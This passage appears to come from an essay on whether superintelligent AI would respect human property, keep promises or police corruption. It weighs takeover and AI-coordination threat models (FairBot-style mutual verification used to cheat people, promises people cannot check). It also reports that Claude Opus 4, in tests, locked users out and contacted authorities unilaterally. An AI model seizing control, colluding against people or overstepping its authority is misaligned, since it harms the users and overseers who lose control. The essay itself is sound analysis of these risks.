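Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. They expect the human residents to end up in control, even if nobody can predict when or how. They think people who legally own most of a world run by superintelligent machines would be in the same position as the mice. They also doubt that there will be a society of AI systems at all, because one system might gain control of everything, or several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals.

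The comparison with hens and mice leaves out people's ability to make agreements. Assadi observes that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his stock. Both belong to the same legal system, and a company that robbed him would alarm other traders. According to Assadi, the worst seizures have tended to happen when two separate societies met suddenly, as when British colonists destroyed the society of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. If many kinds of AI gradually joined companies and institutions that also included people, there might be no obvious way to separate AIs and people into two opposing groups.

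Assadi names three cases in which the argument for shared property rights could fail: one AI might overtake everyone else, AI systems might coordinate so well that they no longer need the existing rules, or they might adopt a rule that only AI systems can own property. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing surge in AI software at 5–10%, largely because the supply of chips and outside data would not grow fast enough to sustain it. The argument depends heavily on that estimate, because a slow transition gives AI systems time to become dependent on the existing law.

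People have some influence over where the line falls. Hanson recommends using the same institutions to settle disputes among robots as between robots and people, and encouraging alliances that include both. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* similarly warns against separate laws for each group, and suggests that a wide variety of robots and human-machine combinations would blur the boundary. These measures might work while people still control the institutions, but strong AI systems could later create a separate law for themselves. They might also have less reason than people to value rule by law. *Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a University of Oxford talk announcement, points out that rules help people cope with limited memory, bias and difficulty coordinating, and strong AI systems might not have those limits.

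### Promises that people cannot check

A young AI might promise to respect people's property in return for being allowed to gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that people should not accept this offer, because they could not tell a sincere promise from a false one and would have no way to punish a superintelligence that broke its word.

They compare this with buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works. So an honest seller loses the sale when too many other sellers are dishonest. Similarly, an AI that would keep its promise might have no way to prove it.

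The AI might not know whether it would keep its word either. It could sincerely intend to and then change as it became more capable, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. It could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would have to trust the tools.

Two AI systems might cooperate better by inspecting each other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they have different code and interact only once. If AI systems could check one another this way and people could not, the AI systems could keep agreements among themselves and still cheat people without damaging their own standing.

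Assadi doubts that this would be easy, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and sharing a network's internal values would not make its future behaviour obvious. Two systems could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a flaw in the third. If AI systems had to judge one another by past conduct, an AI's record of robbing people could again count against it. Better methods of reading AI systems would help them make agreements that excluded people, but if people could use those methods too, a trustworthy AI could prove that it was trustworthy.

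### An agent that objects to corruption for its own sake

Self-interest would matter less if an AI simply disliked theft and bribery. An early reply to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, points out that people would gain far more from an AI that wanted them to do well than from trading with one that didn't. The condition for penalising can include such a motive. Let m be the number of coins the agent would give up to prevent the whole offence. Penalising then pays if

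q(e·D + m) > k + q·r.

With q = 0.5, k = 10 and r = 30, an agent that bears none of the damage will penalise the inspectors if m exceeds 50, even if it has no stake in the port and doesn't expect to be there next year.

An agent may also object to committing an offence itself without wanting to punish others for it. Developers' published principles ask for something close to this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. It treats fraud, coercion and getting around constitutional limits as signs that a bid for power is illegitimate. It also asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional, which would rule out most bribery because such a professional handles entrusted access responsibly and refuses to deceive third parties for a client.

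The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit what Claude itself does and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things. Anthropic also asked Claude to rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic said that Claude's judgement was not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious, and that society had no arrangements for such reports. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, similarly told models not to make enforcing laws or morality a goal of their own, and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples.

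If this training works, the agent will restrain itself and leave punishment to people unless they assign it that job. The self-interested agent in step 5, by contrast, has little reason to restrain itself and punishes other people's offences when it gains from doing so. The trained agent would be safer, but it would not be evidence that the instability of corruption leads intelligent agents to oppose it.

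Published principles describe what developers want, and models don't always comply. When testers showed Claude Opus 4 serious wrongdoing, gave it control of a computer and told it to act boldly, it often locked users out of their systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with the model in May 2025. In one test, it found signs that a drug company had falsified a clinical trial and tried to alert US regulators. The model had no stake in the company, which suggests that training can supply a motive to punish. But the testers had encouraged it to take the initiative, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would do under ordinary instructions.

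Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a trained habit of keeping agreements would survive in a superintelligence. They expect training to produce some related but different preference, which a more capable system would satisfy in ways nobody intended. The same could happen to a trained dislike of corruption, since a system that preferred as few bribes as possible could achieve that by removing everyone who might offer one.

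### Punishing the wrong people

The drug company in the Opus 4 test was fictional, and the testers had written the evidence. Anthropic warned that a model willing to intervene in this way could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. A dishonest official could exploit such a model by planting false evidence against a rival, much as the governor of Kandahar persuaded foreign troops that his rivals were Taliban.

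An agent can also punish many innocent people even if no one deceives it. Suppose it audits 2,000 officials, of whom 100 are corrupt. Its test flags 90% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the honest ones. If it punishes everyone flagged, it punishes 90 corrupt officials and 95 honest ones.

A self-interested agent might keep using a test for corruption that leads it to dismiss honest officials. Suppose it dismisses 90 corrupt officials and 95 honest ones. Each corrupt official dismissed saves the treasury 10 coins, and each wrongful dismissal costs the treasury 1 coin and the official 20. The treasury gains 805 coins, so an agent whose stake is in the treasury would keep using the test, even though the wrongly dismissed officials lose 1,900.

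False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an official has a 90% chance of being punished when corrupt and a 5% chance when honest, and the penalty is 10 coins, honesty saves 8.5 coins on average, more than a bribe worth 4. If poor evidence changes the chances to 60% and 40%, honesty saves only 2 coins, so the official gains more by taking the bribe. The agent could increase the penalty, but honest officials punished by mistake would suffer more too.

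People can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it is corruption. For example, a company might donate to a politician's campaign and later win a contract from that politician's government, which may be legal in one country and bribery in another. A court or legislature can change the rule for such cases, but a powerful agent could apply its own rule everywhere, and nobody could overturn its decisions.

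The agent might also define offences to suit itself. The armed group in Congo that punished thieves also punished people for evading its taxes. An AI that taxed a town by force could call hiding grain from it theft, or treat an official who obeyed a court order against it as corrupt. By the definitions used here, the AI would be the predator and the official would be doing the job properly. The AI would still record a falling rate of theft and a growing number of corrupt officials punished.
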